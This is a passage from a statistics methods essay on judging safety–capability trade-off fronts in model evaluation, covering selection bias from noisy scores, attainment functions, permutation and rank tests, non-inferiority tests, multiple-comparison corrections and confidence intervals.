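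The spread also excludes variation from training the language models. Training every design separately would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained one large network per group of designs and let each smaller design inherit its weights. The search algorithms then used predictions of perplexity and hardware use. The four runs share the same trained weights and differ in the search's random choices and simulated measurement noise. In a safety comparison, every run would need newly trained models for the surfaces to reflect training-seed variance.

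These plots take little work. Watanabe's Python package, which Sukthanker and colleagues used, computes exact surfaces for two objectives and can shade the band between the 25% and 75% surfaces. It is now also available through OptunaHub, a platform for optimization tools. The R package *eaf* draws both surfaces and differences, and *mooplot* (2025) does so in R and Python. Zehavi and colleagues ran each method five times, so they already have the data for such a plot.

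The definition stays the same with more than two objectives, but the surfaces become hard to draw and interpret, so Watanabe's package doesn't support them. An author can still use a table of goals. For three objectives, it could list a few combinations of levels of safety, capability and willingness to answer harmless requests, with the number of runs that attain each one.

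## Why fronts picked from noisy scores look too good

A front keeps the points that scored best, and a point can score well because the model is good or because noise in the test raised its score. The scores on a front are therefore too high on average. Repeated runs don't remove this error, because researchers also pick each run's front from noisy scores. If the fronts of single runs are about 2 points too high, an attainment surface drawn from 20 of them will also be about 2 points too high.

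### The best of eight equal settings

Suppose a developer trains models at eight settings of a parameter that has no effect, so all eight are truly 78% safe. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. Although each score is right on average, the highest of the eight tends to be too high. The highest of eight independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so the best-scoring setting appears, on average, 1.42 × 2 ≈ 2.8 points safer than it is.

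Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that it doesn't depend on normal errors or equally good options. The winner has the highest measured score, so its score is at least as high as that of the truly best option. If scores are right on average, the truly best option's measured score averages its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. So on average, the winner's measured score is at least as high as its true value.

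The next table gives the inflation in points for equally good settings with independent errors, assuming a standard error of 2 points with 440 prompts.

| Settings tried | 110 prompts | 440 prompts | 1,760 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Halving the inflation takes four times as many prompts. The number of settings matters less, since going from 8 to 50 raises the inflation by about 60%.

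Leaderboards have the same problem because they put the highest score first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The two largest estimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

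Inflation is lower when the settings share some of their errors. All the models usually answer the same prompts, and an easy set of prompts raises every score without changing which is highest. If half of the error variance is shared, the inflation for eight settings falls from 2.8 to 2.0 points. Checkpoints from one training run share even more of their errors, so they add less inflation than separately trained models.

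Real differences between the settings also reduce the inflation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated a choice among three options with equally spaced true values. The inflation was 0.85 standard errors when the true values were equal, 0.54 when neighboring values were one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. Their original paper had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54. A sweep with many closely spaced settings therefore produces more inflation than one with a few settings that clearly differ.

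Inflation biases a comparison when it differs between methods. It roughly cancels if the methods have equally many settings, equal noise and similar spacing. Suppose two methods are equally safe, but one has a standard error of 4 points instead of 2 because its training is less stable. With eight equally safe settings each, the unstable method's best score is 5.7 points too high and the other's is 2.8 points too high. The unstable method then appears almost 3 points safer, even if both methods have the same tuning budget.

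### How luck adds points to a front

With two objectives, noise can also create a trade-off that doesn't exist. Suppose eight models are trained with increasing penalty weights, and each increase lowers capability by one point, from 70% to 63%, without changing safety. Only the first model belongs on the front. If the safety scores are noisy, though, a later model joins the front whenever its measured safety beats that of every more capable model. The chance is 1/2 for the second model, 1/3 for the third and so on, so the measured front has 2.7 models on average. A reader would think that a higher penalty weight improves safety while lowering capability.

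*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that a measured front can contain models far from any truly optimal one. Its classifiers predict coin flips, and the two objectives are simplicity and accuracy. Every classifier is right half the time, so only the simplest are optimal. But on a finite sample, more complex classifiers fit the chance patterns better, so the measured front includes classifiers of every complexity.

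They also prove that if every measured score is within c points of the truth, then for each truly optimal model, the measured front contains a model at most 2c points worse on each objective. A noisy sweep will therefore find something close to every good trade-off, but you can't tell from the sweep which points on the front are good.

Measuring the chosen points again shows when noise has made a front look too good. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports noisy simulations whose fronts looked reasonable next to the best known front but did not reproduce when their solutions were re-evaluated.

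Lucky scores do further harm when they determine which settings are tried next. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, tested a search algorithm that picks the setting with the largest expected gain in the hypervolume of the measured front. With noise of 5% of each objective's range, lucky points made its trials cluster in a few places instead of covering the trade-off. A version that accounts for the uncertainty in the front covered the trade-off well. A developer who adds settings around the best-looking points of a sweep risks the same mistake.

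### Three errors, and a user who has to choose

Daulton and colleagues compared search algorithms by the true values of the points that each had tried, which they could compute because they had added the noise themselves. This is common practice, and it removes the inflation. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, objects that it also ignores the user, who has to pick a model without knowing the true values. Branke distinguishes three errors, the first two from earlier work:

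- Exclusion: a model that belongs on the front looks dominated, so the researcher drops it.
- Inclusion: a model that is really dominated looks undominated, so it stays on the front.
- Selection: the user picks the model that looks best for their purpose, although another model on the front is really better for it.

A selection error can occur even if the front contains exactly the right models. Suppose a user weights safety and capability equally and has two models to choose from:

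| Model | True scores | True average | Measured scores | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.66) | 0.73 | (0.84, 0.66) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.60) | 0.74 | (0.86, 0.60) | 0.73 |

The user picks model 1, expects 0.75 and gets 0.73, although 0.74 was available. The ordinary R2 indicator, which averages the best utility over many preference weights, would count 0.75 if computed from measured scores and 0.74 if computed from true ones. Branke's corrected indicator, nR2, counts 0.73, the value the user really gets:

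nR2 = average over preference weights of the true utility of the model with the highest measured utility.

Branke tested the indicators on one artificial problem, adding random errors of up to η to each objective. Lower is better for every indicator in the table. The last two columns give IGD+ and a version of it corrected in the same way, in which the user picks the model that seems closest to an ideal point.

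| Noise η | R2 | nR2 | IGD+ | Corrected IGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 | 6.42 | 6.44 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 | 6.11 | 6.87 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 | 5.52 | 8.17 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 | 4.23 | 8.32 |

The true values are the same in every row. Ordinary R2 improves by 45% as the noise grows, but only because some models look better than they are. nR2 gets slightly worse, which is correct because the simulated users make more mistakes.

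nR2 requires the true values, which nobody has for a language model. But scores on new prompts can replace them. If utility is a weighted average of the two scores, the result is right on average, because the errors on the new prompts have no connection with the user's choice. There is no version for hypervolume yet. Branke also points out that an algorithm can improve its nR2 by leaving out models whose scores are very uncertain, even if they look undominated.

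Selection errors can be severe when the user sets a minimum safety score. Suppose the minimum is 85% and eight settings all have a true score of 83%. If the measured scores have a standard error of 2 points, each setting has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one passes, and the user would then release a model below the minimum.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often noisy scores lead to a bad choice when there is a single objective. The study reanalyzed published tuning runs, mostly of models for tabular data, and left out those where tuning had almost nothing to gain. In about 10% of the remaining runs, the setting with the best validation score did worse on test data than the default or the first setting tried. In about 60%, the final choice did at least as well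 on test data as every setting that had the best validation score earlier in the search. Choosing on noisy scores therefore usually works, even though the winning score is too high.

### Optimistic and pessimistic fronts

The usual remedy in machine learning is to choose a model on validation data and report its score on separate test data. With a front, some of the chosen models may dominate others on the test data. Dropping the dominated models would make the method look too good, because a user who saw only the validation scores might have picked one of them. It would also reward a method for returning as many models as possible, since those dominated on the test data wouldn't count against it.

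Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a protocol that deals with this:

1. Train a model at each setting, score it on validation data, and keep the undominated models.
2. Score the chosen models, and no others, on test data.
3. Form the optimistic front from the chosen models that no other chosen model dominates on the test data.
4. Form the pessimistic front from the chosen models that don't dominate any other chosen model on the test data.
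5. Compute the hypervolume of both fronts. The difference is the approximation gap.

For example, suppose the validation front has three models:

| Model | Validation scores | Test scores | On the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.69) | (0.72, 0.66) | Dominated by model 2 |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.66) | (0.78, 0.67) | Dominates model 1 |
| 3 | (0.90, 0.60) | (0.88, 0.58) | Neither |

The optimistic front contains models 2 and 3, and the pessimistic front contains models 1 and 3. With the reference point (0.50, 0.45), the optimistic front has a hypervolume of 0.075 and the pessimistic front has 0.067, both lower than the 0.084 computed from the validation scores. The optimistic front applies to a user who happens to avoid the dominated model, and the pessimistic front applies to one who happens to pick it.

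One method then beats another if its pessimistic hypervolume is larger than the other's optimistic one. Feurer and colleagues used this rule to compare a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a linear model. Both models classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, using a dataset of 1,000 applicants with 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The objectives were precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags).

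| Settings tried | Forest, pessimistic to optimistic | Linear model, pessimistic to optimistic | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.597 to 0.599 | Linear model |
| 100 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.563 to 0.580 | None |
| 200 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.586 to 0.599 | Forest |
| 500 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.564 to 0.592 | None |

The verdict changes with the number of settings. At 100 settings, the paper's text reports no verdict, but the forest is better by the paper's own rule, since 0.597 is above 0.580. At 500, the forest's gap is 10% of its optimistic hypervolume. Going from 200 to 500 settings raised the forest's validation hypervolume, the score used for choosing, from 0.643 to 0.656, but lowered its pessimistic hypervolume, the worst case for the user, from 0.606 to 0.572.

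These results come from one dataset, with one split and one search per budget, so some of the changes in the verdict may be due to chance. Part of the gap can also come from noise in the 200 test cases, which can make one chosen model appear to dominate another even if every chosen model truly belongs on the front. The optimistic front is also somewhat inflated, because the test scores determine which models are on it.

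### Separating the choice from the report

For language models, the prompts researchers use to pick settings correspond to the validation data. Researchers can then check the chosen settings in three ways, each of which removes a different kind of luck.

| Check | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Score the chosen models on new prompts | Luck with the prompts, the sampled responses and the judge's random errors | Luck with the training seed, and consistent errors of the judge |
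| Retrain the chosen settings with new seeds and score them on new prompts | Luck with the training seed as well | Effects specific to one base model |
| Score the chosen models on another benchmark | Gains that depend on one benchmark's format or judge | Real differences in what the two benchmarks measure |

The bias can be large when few prompts are used for choosing. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 questions for choosing, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, an error that only more new questions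 would reduce.

Splitting a benchmark also makes scores less precise. Halving a set of 440 prompts raises the standard error of each score from 2.0 to 2.8 points. Researchers can recover part of this loss by splitting at random several times, choosing on one half and scoring on the other each time, and averaging the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with choosing and scoring on the same data, for prompts tuned on math and law questions with 11 models. Reusing the data gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average than ten random splits did. A small part of that gap may be real, because choosing on half the data is less reliable. For the model GLM-4 on math with the largest tuning budget, the default prompt scored 25.5%, while the tuned prompt scored 25.7% with reused data and 24.8% with splits. Tuning therefore seemed to help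 only when the data was reused.

If there are too few prompts to split, researchers can estimate the inflation and subtract it. Xu and colleagues draw many random samples of the tasks, pick the winner in each sample, and record how far its score in that sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. They then scale the average excess down to match the size of the full benchmark. In a test on 14 benchmarks, which used half of the tasks to pick the winner and the other half to check its score, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points. The method corrects only for luck in the selection of tasks, and its proofs cover rankings by a single score, not fronts.

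When reporting a front, researchers should plot the new scores of every chosen model, including any that another model now dominates. They can use the new prompts for this purpose only once, because adjusting a setting after seeing the results makes those prompts part of the selection process.

**New seeds.** A lucky seed produces a model that is better than the method usually delivers, so the model will also score high on new prompts. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.1 points across safety-training seeds. With that much variation, the best model from eight equally good settings would score about 3 points above its setting's average. A developer who releases that model keeps the 3 points, but someone who repeats the training should not expect to get them.

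Retraining only the chosen settings, much as Zehavi and colleagues did, saves compute. If a sweep has nine settings and four are on the front, retraining with three new seeds takes 12 runs instead of 27. However, a good setting that missed the front because of an unlucky seed won't be retrained.

**Another benchmark.** New prompts from the same benchmark share its format, its topics and often its judge, so a method that exploits any of these will score well on them too. Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection method, for instance, did well on one test but failed on two of three related ones. Luck with the prompts alone can't explain such a large drop, and a random split of the first test would probably have missed it. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, since the second benchmark may be harder or measure a different kind of safety. Scoring the rival methods on the second benchmark as well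 shows whether the new method keeps its lead.

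## Testing whether the difference between two methods is real

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two methods do not differ. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The calculation has to include every source of chance that the claim covers. For a claim about training methods, this includes variation between training runs, so the test requires training with each method more than once.

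### The run as the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is what a test treats as one independent repeat. For a claim about training methods, that unit is the training run, because only a new run repeats everything a new user of the method would do. Researchers may be tempted to test over prompts instead, because benchmarks supply hundreds of them.

Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of two identical methods and tests both models on the same 440 prompts. With the noise levels from the earlier section on training seeds, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. A significance test over prompts accounts only for noise from sampling responses, which alone would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If a new seed shifts the score about equally on all prompts, the difference will appear significant about 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Sampling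 ten responses per prompt raises this to about 67%, because it reduces only the noise that the test already accounts for.

Checkpoints and knob settings aren't independent repeats. A sweep with eight settings and six checkpoints per setting gives 48 points but only one trade-off curve, so the sample size for comparing methods is one.

The runs also have to vary every factor the claim generalizes over. If the claim is about models in general, the unit of analysis is the base model, so three base models with five seeds each count as three observations rather than 15.

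### Which hypothesis the test rejects

"Method A has a better front than method B" can mean several things, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The methods behave differently in some way | Their fronts have the same distribution | Depends on the kind of difference |
| They differ in how often they attain some goal | Their attainment functions are equal | Largest difference between the attainment functions |
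| A has a higher average hypervolume | The averages are equal | Rank or permutation test on one value per run |
| A attains a given goal more often | Both attain it equally often | Fisher's exact test |
| A is at least as good at every goal | B is better at one goal or more | None of the above |

If two methods have the same distribution of fronts, they have the same attainment function, and therefore the same average hypervolume for any reference point. But two methods with different attainment functions can have equal average hypervolumes, because one is better at the safe end and the other at the capable end. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues point out that two methods can also have the same attainment function but different distributions of fronts.

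Readers often draw the last claim in the table from a plot, but it is by far the hardest to support. Rejecting the hypothesis that the attainment functions are equal shows that the methods differ at one or more goals, and the difference may be reversed at others. An author can instead list a few goals in advance and show that A does better at each of them.

### One number per run

The simplest approach is to compute an indicator such as hypervolume for every run, with the same reference point throughout, and compare the two lists of numbers. For example, suppose a new pair of methods has these hypervolumes over four runs each:

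A: 0.62, 0.64, 0.61, 0.65

B: 0.60, 0.63, 0.58, 0.59

The Mann–Whitney test is a rank test, so it uses only the order of the values. Four runs of A and four of B make 16 pairs, and A has the higher value in 14 of them. If the methods were the same, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight values A would be equally likely. A has the higher value in at least 14 pairs in four of those 70 labelings, and B does in another four. The two-sided p-value is therefore 8/70 = 0.114, so the difference isn't significant even though A's average is higher by 0.03.

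A permutation test uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. It computes the difference between the averages for each of the 70 labelings and finds the fraction of differences that are at least as large as the observed 0.03. That fraction is again 8/70 here because the eight values are equally spaced. *Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008) describes permutation tests as more powerful and better at handling ties, and rank tests as less sensitive to outliers. For large samples, a random selection of labelings is enough.

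In a permutation test with n runs each of methods A and B, there are C(2n, n) ways to assign the method labels, which is the number of ways to choose n of the 2n runs. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/C(2n, n).

| Runs per method | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p | Pairs A can lose with p still below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | Never below 0.05 |
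| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 2 of 25 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 5 of 36 |

With three seeds per method, a common choice, this test can therefore never give a significant result, however large the gap. A one-sided test, which only looks for an advantage of A, gives a p-value of exactly 0.05 when all three A runs beat all three B runs. It is valid only if the author chose the direction before seeing the results.

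A t-test can give a smaller p-value because it assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. For the eight values above, it gives 0.08. Zitzler and colleagues advise against relying on that assumption, since no theory justifies it for the output of search algorithms in general and it is hard to check with fewer than about 100 runs. Three or four seeds can't show that the values are normally distributed, so an author who uses a t-test should say that the result depends on that assumption.

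In the hypervolumes that Lee, Cho and Park reported over five seeds, the gap for harmlessness and helpfulness is so wide that all five runs of one method very probably beat all five of the other, which would give p = 0.008. For summary quality and faithfulness, the lead is only about a sixth of the standard error of the difference, so the data give no reason to prefer either method.

All these results depend on the indicator, so Zitzler and colleagues recommend starting with a test based on dominance alone. Each front's rank is the number of the other method's fronts that are better than it. In their example, the three fronts of one method have ranks 0, 0 and 1, and those of the other have ranks 0, 2 and 3. The test compares the difference between the rank sums, here 5 − 1 = 4, with the differences after reassigning the method labels among the fronts. Because many pairs of fronts are incomparable,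 the researcher has to recompute the ranks after each relabeling and can't use the standard Mann–Whitney tables.

A significant result in this test is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on a reference point or on preferences. But the test can't detect a difference between methods if their fronts cross. In the earlier example with methods F and G, no front from one method is better than any front from the other, so all six ranks are zero and the p-value is 1. Safety methods that mostly trade one objective for the other will often produce this result.

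### Testing all goals at once

The attainment function makes it possible to test for a difference without first reducing each front to a number. Fonseca and colleagues compute the difference between the two empirical attainment functions at every goal and take the largest:

D = max over goals z of |αA(z) − αB(z)|.

This extends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two ordinary distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. To find the p-value, the researcher pools the fronts of both methods, randomly reassigns the method labels, recomputes D, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of relabelings in which D is at least as large as the observed value.

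Searching thousands of goals for the largest difference would normally produce many false positives. The test accounts for this by repeating the same search after every relabeling. If chance alone often produces a large difference somewhere on the plot, the relabeled fronts will often have one too, so the observed difference won't be unusual.

For F and G, the largest difference is 2/3. But all 20 ways to relabel the six fronts give a difference of at least 2/3 at some goal, so p = 1.

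Even five runs per method can be too few to establish a difference. Suppose four of five runs of one method attain a goal, but only one of five runs of the other does. Fisher's exact test is appropriate for a single goal chosen in advance. Five of the ten runs attain the goal, and if the labels were arbitrary, the chance that one method or the other would have at least four of those five successful runs is 52/252 = 0.21. If this is the largest difference on the plot, the p-value of the test over all goals is at least as high, because any relabeling that reproduces this difference also gives a D at least this large. With five runs each, the difference on a goal chosen in advance is significant only if the counts differ by at least four runs, as with five against one or four against none (p = 0.048 for both).

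Two analyses of the control-engineering problem from the section on attainment functions show how the joint test can change the conclusion. The second genetic algorithm was a variant of the first that spreads its solutions more widely. Fonseca and Fleming tested for a difference separately at each point along the 50% attainment surface of the pooled runs. At the 95% confidence level, the variant was better at the extremes and worse in the middle. At 99%, it was no longer significantly worse in the middle. They couldn't say how reliable the overall picture was, because they had done many tests and neighboring tests depend on each other. When Fonseca and colleagues later applied the joint test, the largest difference was 12 of 21 runs, or 0.571, with p = 0.091, so the attainment functions were not significantly different.

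The same team then tested how often a run attains two goals together, and found a difference between the algorithms that the first test had missed (largest difference 0.762, p = 0.016). Finding the critical value for this test took 6.5 hours for this problem and 40 days for a larger one, on a single processor of the time. In the larger problem, with 25 runs each of two local search algorithms, even the simple test found a clear difference (largest difference 0.680, p = 0.004).

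With enough runs, the test detects almost any difference, including ones that don't make either method better. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (Volz, Rudolph and Naujoks, 2016) used 100 runs per method to design decks for a card game, so a difference of about 0.23 was enough for significance. One method scored candidate decks by simulated games and another by quick formulas. The test rejected the hypothesis that their attainment functions were equal, and none of 10,000 relabelings gave a difference as large as the observed one. But Volz and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods finding decks in different regions of the objective space, and three quality indicators gave no clear ranking of the typical fronts for the smaller of two population sizes.

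A significant result should come with a plot that marks the goals where the difference exceeds the critical value and shows which method is ahead there. Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca point out in *The Attainment-Function Approach to Stochastic Multiobjective Optimiser Assessment and Comparison* that a one-sided version is possible if the question is only whether one specified method attains some goals more often. Free software exists for the two-sided test, but the program in *Attainment Function Tools* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and colleagues, 2011) assumes that both methods have the same number of runs.

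### Safer at no cost in capability

Many alignment papers claim that a method improves safety without reducing capability. The safety claim needs a superiority test, where the null hypothesis is that the new method is no safer. The capability claim needs a non-inferiority test, where the null hypothesis is that the new method reduces capability by more than a set margin.

Researchers often skip the second test and say only that the capability loss was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the loss is small, because an experiment with few runs can miss even a large one. In the next table, the new method's accuracy is on average 0.8 points lower than the rival's, the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, and the margin is 2 points. The third column gives the largest loss consistent with the data, which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval from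 the t-distribution.

| Runs per method | p-value for a loss | Plausible loss, up to | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 3.4 points | No |
| 5 | 0.42 | 2.6 points | No |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.96 points | Yes, barely |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.6 points | Yes |
| 40 | 0.02 | 1.4 points | Yes |

With three runs, the loss is far from significant, but it could plausibly be over 3 points. With 40 runs, it is significant but clearly smaller than the margin. An author who relies on the p-value for a loss would claim "no loss" after three runs and have to withdraw the claim after 40, although the 40-run experiment is much better evidence that the loss is small. The capability check by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, had the same weakness, since it disqualified a method only for a clear loss.

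A non-inferiority test doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. The researcher can add the margin to each of the new method's capability scores, then use a one-sided rank test to check whether the shifted scores are higher than the other method's.

The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much capability a user would give up for the expected gain in safety. Otherwise, the researcher could see that a method loses up to 2.6 points and choose a margin of 3 so that it passes. The baseline also matters, because if each new method is compared only with the previous one and may lose up to 2 points, four successive methods could lose nearly 8 points in total without any failing the test. Including the original model in every comparison prevents this.

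Both tests use one safety score and one capability score per run, but each run produces a front of several models. Researchers therefore need a rule for picking one model from each front, such as the safest model above a given accuracy, and have to make that choice using different prompts from those behind the final scores.

Since the claim requires both tests to succeed, each can use the 0.05 level without a correction. If either half of the claim is false, the chance of passing both tests is at most 5%. Requiring both does lower power, the chance of confirming a true claim. If each test alone would succeed 80% of the time, both will succeed between 60% and 80% of the time. The figure is toward the lower end if chance moves models along the trade-off curve, because runs that happen to score higher on safety then tend to score lower on capability.

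### Paired runs

If the two methods share a base model in each pair of runs, the researcher can test the differences within pairs, which removes variation between base models from the comparison. With the standard deviations Chang and colleagues found for base models and safety-training seeds, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of 4.8 points without pairing and 3.0 with it. If the base model affects both methods equally, the paired design needs fewer than half as many runs for the same precision.

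For matched samples, Zitzler and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or a permutation test that swaps labels only within pairs. They note that matching narrows the conclusion. For example, if two search algorithms start from the same initial solutions, the test compares only how well they improve on those solutions.

Swapping only within pairs leaves fewer possible labelings, so the smallest two-sided p-value for n pairs is 2/2ⁿ. Suppose the earlier hypervolumes of A and B were paired in the order listed. A is ahead in all four pairs, by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, but the p-value is still 2/16 = 0.125. With five pairs the smallest possible p-value is 0.063, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six.

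The experiment's design has to determine which runs are paired, because a researcher who pairs them afterward can choose a favorable pairing. A shared seed links runs more weakly than a shared base model does. The seed may give both methods the same order of training examples, but their training steps differ from the start, so their scores may be no more alike than those of unrelated runs.

With a few base models and several seeds for each, the researcher can shuffle the method labels among the runs within each base model. Two base models with four seeds per method allow 70 × 70 = 4,900 labelings, enough for a very small p-value, but the conclusion applies only to those two base models. To generalize to others, the researcher has to average over the seeds and treat each base model as one pair of results, and two pairs are far too few.

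### Several tests at once

Each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If a researcher does 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Zitzler and colleagues use this example and add that reporting only the significant results is utterly misleading. A paper on a training method can easily approach 20 tests, since comparing one new method with six others on three indicators takes 18.

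The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 18 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/18 = 0.0028. With five runs per method, the rank test can't meet this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008. With six runs per method it can, but only if every run of the new method beats every run of the other method.

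Holm's correction is less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection against false positives. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With three tests and p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.045, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three results are significant. With Bonferroni, only the first would be. Guo and colleagues used Holm's correction with the Friedman test, which first checks whether any of several methods differ. With 30 runs per method, they had enough data to use limits stricter than 0.05.

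Researchers also need to correct for choices that don't look like tests. If they try ten reference points and report the one with the smallest p-value, they have done ten tests. They could instead use the largest advantage across all ten reference points as the test statistic and recompute it after every relabeling, as the attainment test does with goals. This usually loses less power than Bonferroni because hypervolumes from nearby reference points are strongly correlated.

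Another option is to test several indicators jointly. Wang, Hernández Castellanos and Eftimov (2020), in *On Statistical Analysis of MOEAs with Multiple Performance Indicators*, compared four search algorithms on 16 problems, with 20 runs each. On one problem, the algorithms overlapped heavily on each indicator alone but formed separate groups when one indicator was plotted against the other. In a joint test, all six pairs of algorithms differed, even after a Bonferroni correction.

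Because a joint test doesn't show which algorithm is better, Wang and colleagues combine the indicators using the weights that most clearly separate the groups, then rank the algorithms by the result. But those weights may not match anyone's preferences, and different weights could reverse the ranking. For safety and capability, the weights should come from the user.

The best protection against false positives is to run few tests. An author can name one main comparison in advance, such as average hypervolume against the strongest competing method, and label all others as exploratory.

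### The size of the difference

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of runs, so it should be reported with an estimate of the difference. In Guo and colleagues' results on RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, the new method has a median of 75.5% and the best gradient-based baseline has a median of 75.0%. With 30 runs each, the difference is significant (p < 0.05), but half a percentage point would matter to few users.

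A common effect size for rank tests is the Vargha–Delaney statistic, which Guo and colleagues also report. It is the share of pairs in which a run of one method beats a run of the other, with ties counted as half. In the example with four runs each, A wins 14 of 16 pairs, so the statistic is 0.875, and a value of 0.5 would mean no difference. The statistic estimates how often someone who runs each method once would get a better result from A, but it doesn't measure how much better.

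The difference between the average hypervolumes measures the size of A's lead. If the hypervolumes in the example are measured from (0, 0) and both axes run from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.03 means that a run of A attains, on average, 3 percentage points more of all possible goals. The 95% interval from the t-distribution extends from −0.005 to 0.065, so the data are compatible with both a tiny disadvantage for A and a lead twice as large as observed.

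Many researchers use bootstrap intervals instead. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed runs with replacement, recomputes the difference each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With few runs, this range is too narrow. For A and B it extends from about 0.005 to 0.053, which would make the lead look significant because it excludes zero. One reason is that the resampled values vary around the average of the observed runs, and the observed runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With four runs, this makes the standard error 13% smaller than it would be with the usual variance correction. Unlike the t-distribution, the bootstrap also doesn't account for how poorly four runs determine the spread. And it can't include results more extreme than the observed ones, so if one training run in ten collapses and none of the four did, the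 interval doesn't reflect that risk.

Resampling prompts instead of runs gives a smooth histogram and often a very narrow interval, but it describes only the finished models.

A researcher can plan the number of runs from a guess at the effect size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two run-to-run standard deviations, a t-test at the 0.05 level needs about 6 runs per method. A gap of one standard deviation needs about 17, and half a standard deviation needs about 64. With only four runs per method, a test of a modest improvement will therefore usually be non-significant, so that result is weak evidence against the improvement.

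Answering questions about unusual runs takes even more runs. Zitzler and colleagues describe how to test whether two methods differ in the worst result to expect from ten runs. Their example uses 30 batches of ten runs per method, or 600 runs for the two methods, which is too many for most language-model training.

### Confidence sets for the best possible frontier

Econometricians have developed formal inference for a different kind of frontier. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant bail. Each algorithm has an average loss, such as an error rate, for each of two demographic groups, and a gap between the groups on a fairness measure. The frontier contains the combinations of these values that no algorithm with the same inputs can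 improve on. The paper extends earlier results by Liu and Molinari, who used one measure for both accuracy and fairness.

Liu and colleagues estimate this frontier from a sample of people and construct a confidence set for it. They also provide a test of whether a fairer alternative to a given algorithm exists. This matters in US employment law, where a hiring procedure can be unlawful if an equally useful and less discriminatory one is available. Outcomes are often known for only some people. For example, nobody observes whether a person held in jail would have reoffended on bail.

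The method assumes that neither group is vanishingly small, that the variation in losses is limited, and that there aren't too many people for whom the two decisions are almost equally good. To estimate the frontier when outcomes are missing, Liu and colleagues also assume that whether an outcome is known depends only on recorded characteristics, and that everyone's outcome had some chance of being observed. For certain measures, they can test an existing algorithm without these last two assumptions. If it fails, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

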